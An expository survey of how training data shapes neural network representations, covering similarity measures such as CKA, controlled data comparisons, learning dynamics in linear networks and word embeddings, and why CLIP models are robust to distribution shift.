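# How training data shapes the representations that neural networks learn

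## What does it mean to say that data shapes a representation, and how is it tested?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer has many simple units, and each unit produces one number, called its activation. Training gradually adjusts the connections between units until the outputs score well on a measure the designers chose. Training also determines what the units in the middle layers respond to. The designers don't specify this, so researchers find out afterwards by measuring.

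A representation is the pattern of activations that a network produces for an input. Researchers usually read it from one layer as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. If the layer has 2,048 units, each input becomes a point in 2,048-dimensional space. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a representation as a function f that assigns a feature vector f(x) to each input x. The individual numbers mean little by themselves. It mostly matters which points are close together, because later layers can easily treat nearby points alike and distant points differently.

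The claim that data shapes a representation is causal. It means that the same network, trained in the same way on different data, would have represented the same inputs differently. Testing it requires a way to measure that difference and a way to keep everything except the data fixed.

### Architecture, objective, size and data

Four things could determine where the points end up:

- Architecture is the fixed wiring of the network before any learning. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. A transformer cuts its input into pieces and combines information from all of them at every layer.
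- The objective is the quantity that training optimises. It might be accuracy on human-supplied labels (supervised training), accuracy in predicting the next word, or success in matching images to their captions (image-text training). Self-supervised objectives need no labels. One common kind pushes two crops of the same photograph towards the same vector.
- Size is the number of adjustable connection strengths, or parameters.
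- Training data is whatever the network received as examples.

The last item needs splitting again, into the number of examples and the training distribution, meaning what the dataset contains and in what proportions. Adding another million photographs from the same source changes only the number, while swapping half the street scenes for satellite pictures changes only the distribution. In practice the two nearly always change together, because the easiest way to get far more images is to take them from somewhere else, so an improvement credited to more data often came from data that was also different.

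Four collections recur in this research:

- ImageNet is a set of labelled photographs. The usual version has over a million of them in 1,000 categories, and a larger version, ImageNet-21k, has about 21,000 categories.
- YFCC is a collection of about 100 million photographs and videos that users of the site Flickr uploaded under open licences, many with titles or tags.
- LAION is a family of open datasets of images paired with text from the web pages where they appeared, running to more than five billion pairs.
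- Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation's public archive of billions of web pages, and much of the text that trains language models comes from it.

LAION's images come from pages in Common Crawl, so an image-text model trained on LAION and a language model trained on Common Crawl may well have learned from some of the same pages, even if unrelated groups built them.

### Scoring how alike two representations are

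Suppose two networks have each produced vectors for the same photographs. We can't compare the vectors directly, because unit 17 in one network has no counterpart in the other, and the vectors may not even have the same length. Neuroscientists had already met this problem when comparing brain recordings with computer models. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed describing each system by how it relates the inputs to one another, which avoids the need to match units.

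In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte took 96 images, half of them of animate things. For each brain region or model, they computed 1 minus the correlation between the response patterns to every pair of images. This gives a 96 × 96 table with zeros on the diagonal and 4,560 distinct pairs. Because the tables all have the same shape, two systems can be compared through their tables, typically by correlating the entries.

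Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative, and probably the most common score in the work on artificial networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. Let X hold one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the other's. Subtract from every column its mean. Then K = XXᵀ is a table whose entry K_ij is the dot product of the vectors for inputs i and j, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. L = YYᵀ is the same table for the other network. In its plain linear form,

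CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij² ),

where each sum runs over all pairs i, j. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, read as long vectors, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Shuffling a network's units, rotating its whole space or multiplying all its activations by one constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because, as they proved, any score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same value for all full-rank representations with at least as many units as there are test inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. With CKA they could match corresponding layers of networks that had started from different random weights, so differences caused by the starting weights don't hide everything else. In an early test of the effect of data, they also found that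 networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones.

Huh and colleagues used a different measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, list its k nearest neighbours in each network, count how many appear on both lists, divide by k, and average over all inputs. A small example shows how this works. Two networks represent five pictures, each with just two numbers:

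| Picture | Network A | Network B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrier | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | poodle | husky |
| poodle | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | terrier | husky |
| husky | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | poodle | terrier |
| car | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | truck | truck |
| truck | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | car | car |

With k = 1 and straight-line distance, the car and the truck keep their neighbour across networks and none of the dogs do. The score is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. Unrelated networks would score k / (n − 1) on average, here 0.25, so 0.4 is not much above chance. With k = 2, every dog's neighbours are the other two dogs in both networks, the car's are the truck and the terrier in both, and the truck keeps only one of its two. The score rises to (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9. CKA for the same five pictures is 14,604 / 14,636 = 0.998.

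So the same pair of networks is 40%, 90% or 99.8% alike, depending on the measure, and all three figures are correct. CKA compares all pairs of inputs, and large distances, such as those between dogs and vehicles, contribute most to the score. The neighbour score with small k depends only on each input's nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues switched to it after finding only a very weak trend with CKA, and argued that the precise similarity of unrelated items may not matter much. They computed it with k = 10 over about 1,000 inputs, where chance is around 0.01. As they widened the neighbourhood towards the full set, the trend became less clear. That trend is their evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models improve, so the choice of measure affects how strong the evidence looks.

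CKA can also be too low or too high for reasons unrelated to content. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can drive raw CKA towards zero even when two networks compute the same function. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the ordinary estimate rises when a representation has many features relative to the number of test inputs. Comparisons between models of different sizes therefore need some correction.

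### Testing for one property at a time

A similarity score compares whole representations, so researchers use a linear probe to test for a particular property, such as the colour of an object. They freeze the network, feed it labelled inputs, and train a single linear layer to predict the labels from the activations. High accuracy on new inputs means that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not necessarily that the network uses it.

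Even when a probe can read a property from a trained network, training may not have put it there. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, before and after training on artificial images. In one set of images, small copies of one letter formed the outline of a larger letter. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, the probe identified the large and small letters each more than 60% of the time, against a chance level of 4.3%. In another set, with coloured and textured shapes, the probe read colour perfectly from the untrained network. Training on one property made that property easier to read, unless it was already at ceiling, and made the others harder to read than before training, though still above chance. Probe results therefore need to be compared with those from an untrained network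 of the same architecture to separate the effects of the data from those of the architecture.

Hermann and Lampinen also found a reason to use probes and similarity scores together. Networks that had learned to report both an easy feature and a hard one had representations very similar to those of networks trained on the easy one alone, because the hard feature accounted for so little of the total variation that it barely affected the similarity score. *Representation Biases*, which discusses the same problem for neuroscience, adds that a feature's prevalence in the data can have a similar effect. In a study of training data, changing how common a feature is may therefore change how strongly the network represents it, and with it the similarity score, without adding or removing any information.

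### Controlled comparisons

Even a perfect score shows only that two representations differ. Attributing the difference to data requires a controlled comparison between models that differ in one factor and are otherwise as similar as possible.

Publicly released models seldom differ only in their training data. A company training a new model wants it to beat the last one and changes whatever helps, so a new architecture tends to arrive with a bigger dataset and a revised objective. Some combinations of data and objective barely exist, because image-text training needs captions and ImageNet comes with category labels. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they compared 64 public vision models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, every model trained on ImageNet-21k was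 supervised, and no image-text model had trained on either version of ImageNet. The image-text models formed a separate cluster in their analysis. The objective could be the cause, which is the explanation they favour, but so could the captioned web data that all of these models shared. They point out this overlap between objective and data.

Holding the architecture fixed isn't enough to isolate the effect of data either. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* compares networks of two architectures trained on different collections, including ImageNet, the 400 million image-text pairs behind OpenAI's CLIP model, and 3.5 billion Instagram images. The ImageNet networks predicted the responses of neurons best, which is decent evidence that more images don't always help on this measure. But the networks trained on CLIP's pairs also used CLIP's objective,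 and the collections differ in content as well as by a factor of thousands in size, so the result doesn't show which property of ImageNet mattered.

One remedy is to search a large pool of existing models for sets that match on everything but one property, as Conwell and colleagues (2024) did with 224 models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. Training the networks oneself gives a cleaner comparison but takes more compute. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of one self-supervised transformer from scratch. The copies had the same architecture, objective and size (300 million parameters and 24 layers), and each received 10 million images for the same number of training steps. Only the training distribution differed. One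 copy received ordinary photographs (from Instagram, street views and ImageNet), one satellite images, and one microscope images of cells.

They also trained the same architecture on 1.7 billion ordinary photographs. Comparing this network with the copy trained on 10 million comes close to testing the effect of the number of images alone, although the batch size (how many images the network processes per step) also changed, from 2,048 to 4,096.

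Even this careful design has two limits. Satellite images and ordinary photographs differ in viewpoint, colour, scale and the objects they show, so the comparison can establish that distribution matters but not which part of it matters. Raugel and colleagues also compared all three networks with human brain responses to everyday pictures. These pictures were quite unlike the training images of two of the networks, and a test on satellite images might have ranked the three differently.

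### The inputs used for the test

The worry about test images applies to every score above, since each is computed on a chosen set of inputs. To measure how much the choice matters, Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA for every pair of their 64 models on each of 23 image datasets. They then checked whether pairs that scored relatively high on one dataset also did so on another. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So the ranking of model pairs mostly carried over, but far from completely, and it did so least for photographs of aircraft and for medical images. Two other similarity measures gave similar results, so the pattern isn't specific to linear CKA.

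*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), a short workshop paper, points out that a CKA score reflects both whether two networks sort inputs into the same broad categories and whether they arrange the inputs within each category in the same way. When the test images span many categories, agreement on categories dominates the score. Any two competent classifiers will separate dogs from cars, so they get a high score even if they have little else in common.

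The five-picture example shows this. Removing the car and the truck, which leaves only the three dogs, lowers CKA from 0.998 to 1/49, or about 0.02, even though neither network has changed.

The activations can be written as X = M + W, where each row of M is the average vector for that input's category and each row of W is the input's difference from that average. The table of dot products, XXᵀ, is then the sum of MMᵀ, WWᵀ and two cross terms. When the categories are well separated, MMᵀ is by far the largest term. If all inputs belong to one category, every row of M is the same, so subtracting the column means makes M zero and leaves only WWᵀ.

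In a public contest, the Re-Align workshop (2026) on comparing representations asked entrants to find 1,000 images on which a pool of vision models would differ as much as possible. Each entry's score was 1 minus the average CKA over all pairs of models. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only pictures of dogs and their wild relatives, though one might expect bizarre or highly varied images to do best. It scored 0.554, so the average CKA was about 0.446 across roughly 141 models.

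That number overstates the effect of restricting the category. The entrants started from 6,250 canine images and ran a long computer search for the 1,000 that gave the lowest CKA on a sample of 25 models, so the search accounts for part of the result. The paper's statement that the restriction removes the categorical signal "entirely" also seems too strong. The restriction removes the coarse structure, but the images came from 125 ImageNet classes, 118 of them dog breeds, and a network trained on ImageNet labels has learned to tell those classes apart. The central point still holds, since it follows from the formula.

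The standard advice, given by Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, is to use as diverse a set of inputs as possible, ideally combining natural inputs with controlled ones that separate confounded features, whereas the winning entrants recommend inputs from a single category. Both can be right, because a diverse set helps show whether a result generalises, while a uniform set helps show whether two networks share anything beyond broad categories. The second question matters a great deal when studying training data. If two networks trained on different images both separate animals from vehicles, a high CKA over mixed photographs could hide most of the effect of the difference in data.

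The contest's other track asked for the 20 models with the most similar representations. The same team expected transformers to do best but won with small convolutional networks, which had an average CKA of 0.759. (The two averages aren't comparable because they come from different models and images.) Their report, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, attributes the result to capacity, arguing that small networks have little room to differ and so learn similar solutions. That may be right, but the team searched a ready-made pool of models and did not run a controlled comparison. The pool mixed classifiers with image-text models, and shared training data or a shared objective could also have made the small networks similar.

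## By what mechanism do the statistics of the data become features in the network?

A network learns the statistics of its training data indirectly, through gradient descent, the standard training procedure. After each small batch of examples, gradient descent changes every connection slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Changes that help on many examples add up, while changes that help on only a few tend to cancel out. Nobody can follow this process exactly in most networks, but for some very simple ones the equations have exact solutions, which give the learned features directly from the statistics of the data.

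### Strong correlations first

The classic solvable case is the deep linear network, whose units only add up their weighted inputs, without applying a nonlinear function to the sum as units in practical networks do. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed a network with one hidden layer, which computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations and W₂ turns those into the output y. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the hidden layer changes how the network learns.

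If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and vary equally, everything that matters about the dataset is in one table, the sum of yxᵀ over all examples, which records how strongly each output in y goes with each input in x. The singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each of which links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs with a strength s. If the inputs are names of living things and the outputs are their properties, the mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the mode that separates canaries from robins, because more items and properties follow it.

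Let a be the strength of the connections from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength of those from the hidden layer to its output pattern. In the simplest case, where the modes don't interfere with one another, gradient descent changes them at the rates

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is a time constant (the inverse of the learning rate). If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab, which is the strength with which the network currently implements the mode, follows

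τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth stops when u reaches s. It starts slowly because of the factor u: connections into the hidden layer are of little use until there are connections out of it, and the reverse. While u is tiny, it grows almost exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so a stronger mode takes off sooner. Here are two modes of strength 4 and 1, both starting at u = 0.001, with τ = 1:

| Time | u for the mode of strength 4 | u for the mode of strength 1 |
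|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 |

The network has half learned the strong mode at time 1.04 and the weak mode at time 3.45. At time 2, it has completely learned the distinction the strong mode represents but has hardly learned the weak mode's, although both distinctions were in the data from the start.

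Some of this inequality remains after training. With a = b, a fully learned mode has a = √s, so the variance it produces in the hidden layer is proportional to s. The mode of strength 4 ends up with four times the variance of the other, even though the network implements both perfectly. Saxe and colleagues showed that if the hidden layer is too small for all the modes, the network ends up with only the strongest ones that fit.

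Learning the strong correlations first requires at least one hidden layer as well as unequal correlations. Without the hidden layer, the equation becomes τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode gets halfway to its final value at about the same time, whatever its strength. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of this influence of depth on learning.

Saxe and colleagues also trained a mildly nonlinear network on 32 items, each with 1,000 properties generated by a branching tree. Its learning curves were close to the linear solution, though the researchers expected this agreement to depend on the task. The review *Neural networks* (2023) notes that the linear theory also qualitatively reproduces a pattern from child development, in which broad distinctions between concepts appear before fine ones.

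### Simple and common features

A linear network can't learn some features. One example is whether an odd number of four switches are on. If this feature determines the label, it predicts the label perfectly, but no single switch is correlated with the label, so the input-output correlations are all zero. In nonlinear networks, learning therefore depends on how hard a feature is to compute as well as how well it predicts the label.

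Hermann and Lampinen designed their artificial datasets to separate these two factors. One contained 100,000 images, covering every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. From it they drew training sets in which two features predicted the label equally well, for example with all triangles red, so that a network could use either. In both architectures they trained, colour became much easier to read from the network's representations than shape, and shape much easier than texture. In some cases the less readable feature became harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

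Both features were equally correlated with the label, so correlation can't explain this ranking. The ranking matched how easily a linear probe could read the features from an untrained network. It probably also depends on how the features look in a given set of images, because networks trained on ImageNet photographs often rely on texture rather than shape.

A network can rely more on an easy feature than a hard one even when the easy feature is less reliable. In a second dataset, the inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A hard feature, which required combining the digits nonlinearly, agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network still relied more on an easy feature when that feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time. There were only 256 training examples, though, and a larger dataset might have reversed the result.

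Hermann and Lampinen then compared whole networks by tabulating how differently each one represented pairs of images and correlating the tables. Networks trained on the same task were much more alike than networks trained on different tasks, and layer and architecture mattered little by comparison. The correlations still varied a lot by task. Two networks trained to report shape had a correlation of 0.62, while two trained to report texture had a correlation of 0.41. Networks trained on different tasks resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other.

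This is good evidence that what a network has to predict shapes its representation, but it supports a narrower claim than "data matters more than architecture". The tasks drew on the same pool of images and differed in which property served as the label. In terms of the linear theory, the experiment changed the correlations between inputs and outputs but not the correlations among inputs. The comparison also didn't include transformers.

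In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition between features by training networks with a separate output for each feature, so that every feature was equally necessary. They measured a feature's share of the representation by variance explained, which is how much of the variation in activations across inputs a linear regression can predict from that feature's value alone.

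*Representation Biases* describes a basic experiment in which a small fully connected network received 32 binary inputs and was trained to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned to output both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

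Part of the gap arises because the network learns the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature to completion before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature through several different intermediate combinations of the inputs, and much of the resulting activity doesn't correspond to the feature's final value. The gap disappeared when the hard feature was trained first and the regression accounted for every pattern of the four relevant inputs.

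They also varied frequency. Among features of equal difficulty, those present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than those present in 50%, again with perfect accuracy on both. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to common features receiving more updates, which makes the network learn them earlier. But some of the gap may come from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature present in a share p of the inputs has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.09 for p = 0.1. Even if both features moved the activations equally far whenever they appeared, the common one would explain almost three times as much variance. A rare feature's small share of the variance therefore doesn't by itself show that the network responds to it weakly.

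### From word counts to geometry

These experiments all used labels that the researchers chose. Language models instead learn from text alone by predicting other words in it, and a simple model of this kind of learning can also be solved mathematically. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives every word a vector (its embedding) and adjusts the vectors so that words that often appear near each other have large dot products. It uses only how often each pair of words occurs together.

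Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's objective with a close approximation that they could solve. Let P_ij be the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of words i and j, and P_i the overall share of word i. Training then amounts to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce, as closely as possible, the table

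M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry of M is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they occur together twice that often. The eigenvectors of M split it into patterns, each with a strength (its eigenvalue), as the singular value decomposition did for the linear network. These patterns appear in the embeddings one after another, strongest first, each following the same kind of S-shaped curve.

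The approximate model, trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, learned much the same features as word2vec. The words closest to its strongest component were common names (such as jones, david and frank), which reflects how many Wikipedia articles are biographies. The next two components corresponded to government and geography. A different corpus would presumably have produced different components.

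The objective also strongly affects which of the data's statistics become features. On a standard test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", word2vec scored 68.0% and direct factoring of M scored 66.3%. Factoring the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), a more traditional table made from the same counts, scored only 8.4%. The logarithm is hugely negative for words that almost never occur together, and those pairs mostly determine the fit.

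### Why the months form a circle

A language model's vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle, in calendar order, when plotted along the two directions in which they vary most. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the single assumption that how often two months occur together in text, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Under this assumption, April and May occur together as often, relative to chance, as October and November.

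Number the months from 0 to 11. Under the assumption, M_ij = C(i − j), where C depends only on the distance round the calendar and is the same in both directions. Take the list of twelve numbers cos(2πkj/12), a wave that goes through k cycles in a year, and multiply it by M. Writing j as i − d, with d running once round the year, gives

Σ C(d) cos(2πk(i − d)/12) = cos(2πki/12) Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12) + sin(2πki/12) Σ C(d) sin(2πkd/12).

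The last sum is zero because C is the same for d months ahead and d months back, while the sine changes sign. This leaves the original wave multiplied by a constant, λ_k = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12), so the wave is an eigenvector of M with strength λ_k. The same steps give the same λ_k for the sine wave, so each number of cycles from 1 to 5 contributes a pair of equally strong patterns.

The wave with k = 0 is the same for every month, and it drops out when one subtracts the average. Of the others, k = 1 is the strongest if C falls off smoothly with distance, since a curve that is high for neighbouring months and low for opposite ones looks most like a single yearly cycle. Embeddings weight each pattern by √λ_k, so in the two leading directions month i sits at

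√(λ₁/6) × (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)).

These points lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart. As a made-up example, suppose C is 0.6 for a month with itself and falls by 0.1 for each month of distance, reaching 0 for months half a year apart. Then λ₁ is about 1.49, the radius is about 0.5, and the circle accounts for 83% of the variance among the twelve vectors. The faster waves account for the rest, as smaller oscillations in other dimensions.

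In Wikipedia the assumption holds approximately, and C falls off roughly exponentially. Karkada and colleagues had to leave May out when finding the circle's plane for the word embeddings, because "may" is also a verb. The same logic applies to historical years, but they form an open curve because the sequence doesn't wrap round. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers them so heavily that those years don't fit the pattern of their neighbours.

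The circle appears even when months occur together no more often than chance. Karkada and colleagues reset the entries for every pair of months to the chance level and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, and the circle was still there, in the right order. They explain this by the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, and the months get their positions from such words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

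The seasonal pattern is robust because its strength grows with the number of seasonal words, whereas the edit changes only the 144 entries for pairs of months, however large the vocabulary is. A feature that runs through the whole corpus is therefore very hard to remove by deleting the passages that express it most directly. An isolated fact has far less support from other words, so its frequency in the text probably matters more.

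### What is left to architecture and optimiser

In these theories, strong regularities in the data become prominent features, but how strictly this holds depends on choices other than the data, such as the training objective. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which also traces concepts to the principal components of text statistics, shows that reweighting a simplified model's objective makes the model learn all the components at the same time rather than one by one.

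Architecture can reverse a bias. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, shape and texture together, colour took up the most variance in plain convolutional networks. Shape took up the most in ResNets, which add shortcut connections that skip layers, even though both kinds of network learned colour fastest. With three objects per image and yes-or-no labels, the ResNets also favoured colour and texture over shape. The optimiser (the variant of gradient descent) mattered mainly in combination with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With moderate dropout, the small fully connected networks ended up slightly favouring the hard feature when trained with the optimiser Adam, but kept favouring the easy one when trained with plain gradient descent.

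Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, divide up the influences more exactly for one property: whether a concept has the same direction in every context. Take objects that are square or round and red or blue. The step from round to square among red objects may or may not be parallel to the same step among blue ones, and α is the cosine of the angle between the two. For a linear network with one hidden layer, they prove that α ends at

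α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x measures how strongly the inputs encode particular combinations of shape and colour relative to shape itself, and ν_y measures the same for the labels. With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, α is 0.82. If the labels encode shape and colour separately, ν_y = 0 and the directions are perfectly parallel for any inputs.

In this network, the data alone determine the endpoint, but the size of the starting weights determines how high α gets along the way, and additional layers raise it. With ReLU, the common nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, α depends less on the labels and more on the inputs. In a deep convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on images of simple 3D shapes, α levelled off well below 1. They could check one prediction of their theory in large models, that directions are less parallel after a nonlinearity than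 just before it. They found evidence for this in DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, and in Google's language model Gemma 4.

The evidence on word geometry is weaker for large models than for embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months and curve of years in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, and similar patterns for the map of US states. There is good reason to expect some of the theory to carry over from embeddings, since earlier work indicates that language models learn pairwise word statistics before more complicated ones. But large models also use context, and word embeddings can't. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't cover.

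The strongest pattern among Gemma's state vectors separated names that the model's tokeniser (the component that cuts text into pieces) splits in two, such as New York, from names it leaves whole. This pattern had nothing to do with geography, and Karkada and colleagues set it aside before comparing the maps. More importantly, they altered the word statistics only for the embeddings and examined Gemma as released. The match is therefore what we would expect if co-occurrence produced Gemma's geometry, but showing that it did would require training the same language model twice, on text with and without the co-occurrence pattern.

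## Why do CLIP models cope better with unfamiliar kinds of images?

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, loses much less accuracy than earlier models when test images differ from typical ImageNet photographs. To find out why, researchers have trained CLIP models many times on different data.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, and researchers use the name for the training method as well as for OpenAI's own models. It has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, whose output vectors have the same length. Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions. Let s_ij be the cosine of the angle between the vectors of image i and caption j, divided by a number τ, the temperature, which the model learns too. The loss for image i, which Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) write out in *Interpreting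 CLIP*, is then

−log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ),

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the image's own caption. A matching term does the same for each caption and its image, and training minimises the average of the two.

In a batch of two pairs with τ = 0.1, an image might have a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, which makes the values of s 3 and 1. The correct caption then gets a probability of e³ / (e³ + e) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Training lowers the loss further by moving the image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from the other caption's.

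A trained CLIP model can classify images without any labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. One writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a lion", and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine with the image's vector. One can therefore test CLIP on ImageNet's categories, and on five other test sets that share them:

- ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs, which its makers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.
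- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet objects.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects from random viewpoints and against random backgrounds.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard ResNet-50 got wrong.

The differences between ImageNet and these sets are called natural distribution shifts, because nobody altered the images by computer, for example by adding noise. People do equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Most models trained on ImageNet labels lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy between the two, while OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Years of work on better training methods had produced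 no such improvement.

### Effective robustness

A smaller drop can simply mean a better model, because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted sets too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a measure that allows for this, effective robustness. One takes many ordinary ImageNet models, plots their accuracy on a shifted set against their accuracy on ImageNet, and fits a curve β. The effective robustness of a new model f is its height above the curve:

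ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)).

Converting each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), turns the curve into a straight line. So β has the form logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, with w and b fitted to the data.

As a made-up example, let w = 1, and suppose that ordinary models with 75% on ImageNet get 63% on ImageNetV2. Then b = logit(0.63) − logit(0.75) = 0.53 − 1.10 = −0.57. Three models might compare as follows:

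| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Predicted by β | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 63% | 12 | 63% | 0 |
| B | 85% | 76% | 9 | 76% | 0 |
| C | 75% | 69% | 6 | 63% | +6 |

Model B has a smaller drop than model A, but the difference is no larger than model B's higher ImageNet accuracy predicts. Only model C has a smaller drop than its ImageNet accuracy predicts, so only its result needs a further explanation.

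Training on a random subset of the same images lowers a model's accuracy but keeps it on the same line. Effective robustness therefore depends much more on the training distribution than on the number of examples, which makes it useful for studying training data. In the 2020 tests, the main models above the line had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, but some models with extra data gained no effective robustness.

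### Five candidate causes

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. OpenAI's researchers had already found that architecture and model size made no difference to its robustness. Fang and colleagues considered five remaining explanations: the number of training images, their distribution, training with language, testing with text prompts, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the number of images because of the experiments with random subsets.

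Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and real captions to test the effect of language in training. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags from the photographs' original pages. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images from the standard ImageNet training set, and for 94% of them the text includes the class name. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text, and trained the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the same images with labels. On most of the shifted sets, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

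The best of these models trained on the original text reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the conclusion depends on the same linear trend holding at higher accuracies.

In their second experiment, Fang and colleagues used data that does make CLIP more robust: YFCC-15M, a subset of YFCC with nearly 15 million captioned images. They started with a network trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the images that matched exactly one class (about 1.7 million), and trained the network to predict these labels. This classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, while a CLIP model trained on all the captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than ImageNet models, even though the classifier had used captions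 only as a source of crude labels.

Prompts do not explain CLIP's robustness either. Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred tests in which they varied the class names and the sentences around them, even adding random words. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, since they are equally bad on every test set. Several models trained on ImageNet photographs with contrastive and related self-supervised methods showed little or no effective robustness, which is evidence against the loss function as the explanation.

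The remaining explanation is the training distribution. There is also direct evidence for it, since moving from ImageNet to YFCC raised robustness under both kinds of training. Language still helps indirectly, because captions let people train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), Feuer, Joshi and colleagues tested whether a network trained on labels could match OpenAI's CLIP with much less data. They built JANuS, a dataset covering 100 ImageNet classes in which every image has both a label and a caption. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million of these images was about as accurate and robust as CLIP's ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million images.

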